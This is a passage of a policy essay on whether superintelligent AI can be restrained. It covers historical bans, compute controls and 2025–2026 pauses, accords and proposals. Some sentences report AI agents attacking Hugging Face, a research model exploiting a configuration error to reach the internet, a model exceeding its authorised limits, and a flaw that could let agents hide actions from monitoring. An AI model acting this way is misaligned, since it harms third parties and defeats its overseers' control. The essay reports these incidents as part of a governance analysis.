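One of O'Sullivan's examples supports premise 5 more than his own argument. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman over doubts about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within a week. O'Sullivan concludes that profit was what mattered all along. If he is right, the board, one of the few bodies with the formal power to restrain a leading laboratory, lost that power almost as soon as it tried to use it.

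O'Sullivan wants the public to decide whether to build AGI, but he does not claim that it will never arrive. He proposes citizens' assemblies, public ownership of some computing power, proof of safety before companies release a system, and international limits on the most dangerous research. He says little about how to get rival states to accept such limits, which is the hardest part of the problem.

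### Technologies that people have restrained

People don't always build what they can. After scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, dozens of countries banned the cloning of human beings. Chinese scientists have since cloned monkeys, so the technical obstacles have probably shrunk, but thirty years after Dolly, nobody has credibly reported a cloned child.

There was never much money in cloning people, however, and a country gains no advantage over its rivals by doing it. The cloning ban can also survive an occasional violation. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke a similar taboo by editing the genes of embryos that became babies. A court jailed him, and other scientists did not follow his example. But a single violation of a ban on ASI might defeat its purpose.

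Supersonic airliners are a closer parallel in one respect, because governments thought they were in a race. President Kennedy committed the United States to building one in 1963, after Britain and France had agreed to build Concorde and while the Soviet Union was working on its own. Congress cut off the money in 1971, despite warnings that America would fall behind. Concorde flew passengers until 2003, and no supersonic airliner has replaced it.

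The United States lost very little by giving up on building supersonic airliners, because the aircraft burned too much fuel and made too much noise to earn back their costs. AI companies, by contrast, have rapidly growing revenue. Restraint can also weaken over time. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the noise, but in 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban.

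Biological weapons are the most relevant case, since they were a military technology pursued by rival great powers. President Nixon gave up America's biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for other countries to do the same. An international convention banned them in 1972, and most countries seem to have complied. But the convention had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly built up a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory and killed at least 66 people, and the government falsely blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

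Nixon could give up biological weapons because America had nuclear weapons and its generals saw little use for biological ones. No military planner would say ASI has little use. But biological weapons can infect the side that uses them, and a superintelligence that nobody controls would similarly threaten its makers. If governments come to believe this, they will have a selfish reason not to build one.

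These cases show that not every possible technology gets built. They are weaker evidence about ASI, because none of the three technologies offered the prospect of both enormous profits and a decisive advantage over rival states.

### Why big data centres make restraint easier

The Soviet programme stayed hidden partly because a germ laboratory can look like a vaccine factory. A gigawatt data centre is much harder to hide because it needs as much electricity as a city, and SemiAnalysis already counts such sites from pictures. The supply of chips is also easy to watch. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the processors for AI. Five American companies own 71% of the world's AI compute.

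If premise 3 is true and compute is the binding constraint, a government that controls the chips can control how fast AI advances, which makes premise 5 less likely. If premise 3 is false and a few clever researchers could build ASI on existing chips, stopping them would be much harder, but ASI wouldn't depend on building more data centres. In the earlier illustration, if the truth of premise 3 lowers the chance of premise 5 from 80% to 60%, the overall probability falls from 41% to 31%.

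Defenders of inevitability can fairly reply that even if governments can use this power, they may choose not to, but that would make ASI a political choice rather than something that "can't be stopped". Governments have already used some of this power for other purposes, as with American export controls on chips and New York's moratorium on large data centres.

From outside a data centre, inspectors could not easily tell whether its chips were being used to train a model or to answer customers' questions, so they would need access to the operator's records or to chips that keep a reliable log. Stopping construction would also leave companies with the chips they already have, which are equivalent to 20 million H100s.

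A limit on training compute would also have to get stricter every year. If efficiency triples annually, a level of ability that needs a 1,000-megawatt site today would need only about 1.4 megawatts after six years (1,000 ÷ 3⁶), and a site that small is easy to hide. The limit would slow these efficiency gains, since researchers need chips to discover better methods, but probably wouldn't stop them. Controlling data centres therefore looks sufficient to delay ASI by years, but a permanent ban would need other measures as well.

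### What happened in 2025 and 2026

Campaigners, companies and governments tried several kinds of restraint between October 2025 and November 2026.

| Event | Whom it bound | How long it lasted | Did rivals follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | Nobody | A standing appeal | No leading laboratory gave up its plans |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, summer 2026 | Nobody | A standing appeal | OpenAI and Anthropic soon began to talk of "pacing" |
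| OpenAI's first training pause, August 2026 | OpenAI | Two weeks | Anthropic paused some risky training |
| Amodei's essay, 12 September 2026 | Anthropic, to one of its three steps | Still in force | OpenAI made the same pledge; Musk only agreed |
| OpenAI's second training pause, September 2026 | OpenAI | At most 11 days | Google went on releasing models |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | Unclear | No clear sign of it |
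| US–China dialogue, from 25 September 2026 | Neither government | Meant to continue | Both agreed to talk |
| White House Accord, 29 September 2026 | Nobody, legally | No fixed term | Six companies signed together |
| Anthropic's training delay, announced 30 November 2026 | Anthropic | At least six weeks | Too early to tell |
| OpenAI's proposed limits, 30 November 2026 | Nobody | Only a proposal | Too early to tell |

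The letter followed the July attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the letter as a call by leading safety experts for countries, by implication America and China, to coordinate their pace. It appears to be the July letter that Constantin says 1,134 employees of OpenAI and other AI companies signed. Many of the people who would have to build superintelligence therefore want a way to slow down.

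OpenAI's August pause was the first time it had stopped any of its AI development over safety. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes OpenAI's decision to the attack and to early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. The pause covered reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks. The same month, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks. It was probably responding to incidents with its own models as much as to OpenAI's example.

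OpenAI stopped training again in September, after one of its research models exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI then set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. The pause left little time for outside checks. Three weeks later, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several other weaknesses in an earlier review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

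Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests. That decision may have been costly for OpenAI, but a company that keeps a model from the public can still use it internally, including to help build the next one.

Google did not slow down. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who succeeded Demis Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind in August, said that being at the frontier is "priority zero" (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) counts four new Gemini models between 13 October and 18 November. Google's parent company expects to spend about $205 billion this year. Defenders of premise 5 can cite this as a strong example of one company carrying on after another stops.

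### Which kinds of restraint rivals copied

Rivals have quickly copied commitments that are easy to make. On the day Amodei promised to let in outside evaluators, Altman wrote that OpenAI would "do the same" (Financial Express, *‘We must slow the pace’*, 2026). Elon Musk replied only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan. Amodei calls such imitation a "race to the top". He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then nearly always become more interested in those practices.

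The copying may be shallower than it looks. According to thezvi, neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because the evaluators would see trade secrets. thezvi also points out that Anthropic has to stay near the front for its example to influence others, which pushes its rivals to go faster too.

Nobody has yet matched Anthropic's most expensive step, delaying its next training run from November to January, but Anthropic announced the delay only on 30 November. Tech Trenches objects that no outsider saw the original date or will see the new one. The delay is probably real, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. It kept releasing products in the meantime, including two new models ten days before its shares began trading. Investors at least didn't punish the company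 for the delay. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though the rise may have had nothing to do with the delay, since index funds had to buy that day.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what qualifies. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every leading laboratory. This would do much more to solve the collective-action problem, because no company would lose ground to a domestic rival by obeying. If new generations would otherwise arrive every six months, a 90-day wait would stretch the interval to about nine months, which would delay ASI but not prevent it.

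### What governments have done

No American law yet requires such a wait, and the president doesn't want to slow AI down. On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The same day, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) that he had also said America was "not going to be putting on brakes".

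His administration has nevertheless begun to talk to China. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that, after Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Neither limits what anyone may build. In the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their strategic weapons nine years after setting up their hotline. A similar delay would be far too long if Amodei's or Altman's dates are right.

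Courts may act without waiting for an agreement. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had endangered the public by knowingly developing models without the necessary safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*. The case has only just begun, but if the state wins, racing to build superintelligence will become more expensive for every company that operates there, just as a fine for defecting changes the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma.

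### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI's statement of 30 November comes closest to a proposal not to build ASI. It calls for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, because people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding, even if its makers had designed it perfectly. A strict limit would rule out ASI as Nick Bostrom defines it.

The limits would loosen, however, as safety methods and human abilities improved. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the test to be whether people can still monitor what a model does. These limits would in effect allow superintelligence in stages. In the same statement, OpenAI calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

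Eight days earlier, Jakub Pachocki had proposed common limits based on perplexity. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out that Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX would all have to accept the same measurements and restrictions. Constantin notes that OpenAI didn't say in its later statement where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories respected it, or what would happen to any that didn't. Until somebody answers these questions, the proposal doesn't oblige any laboratory, including OpenAI, to stop at a particular level.
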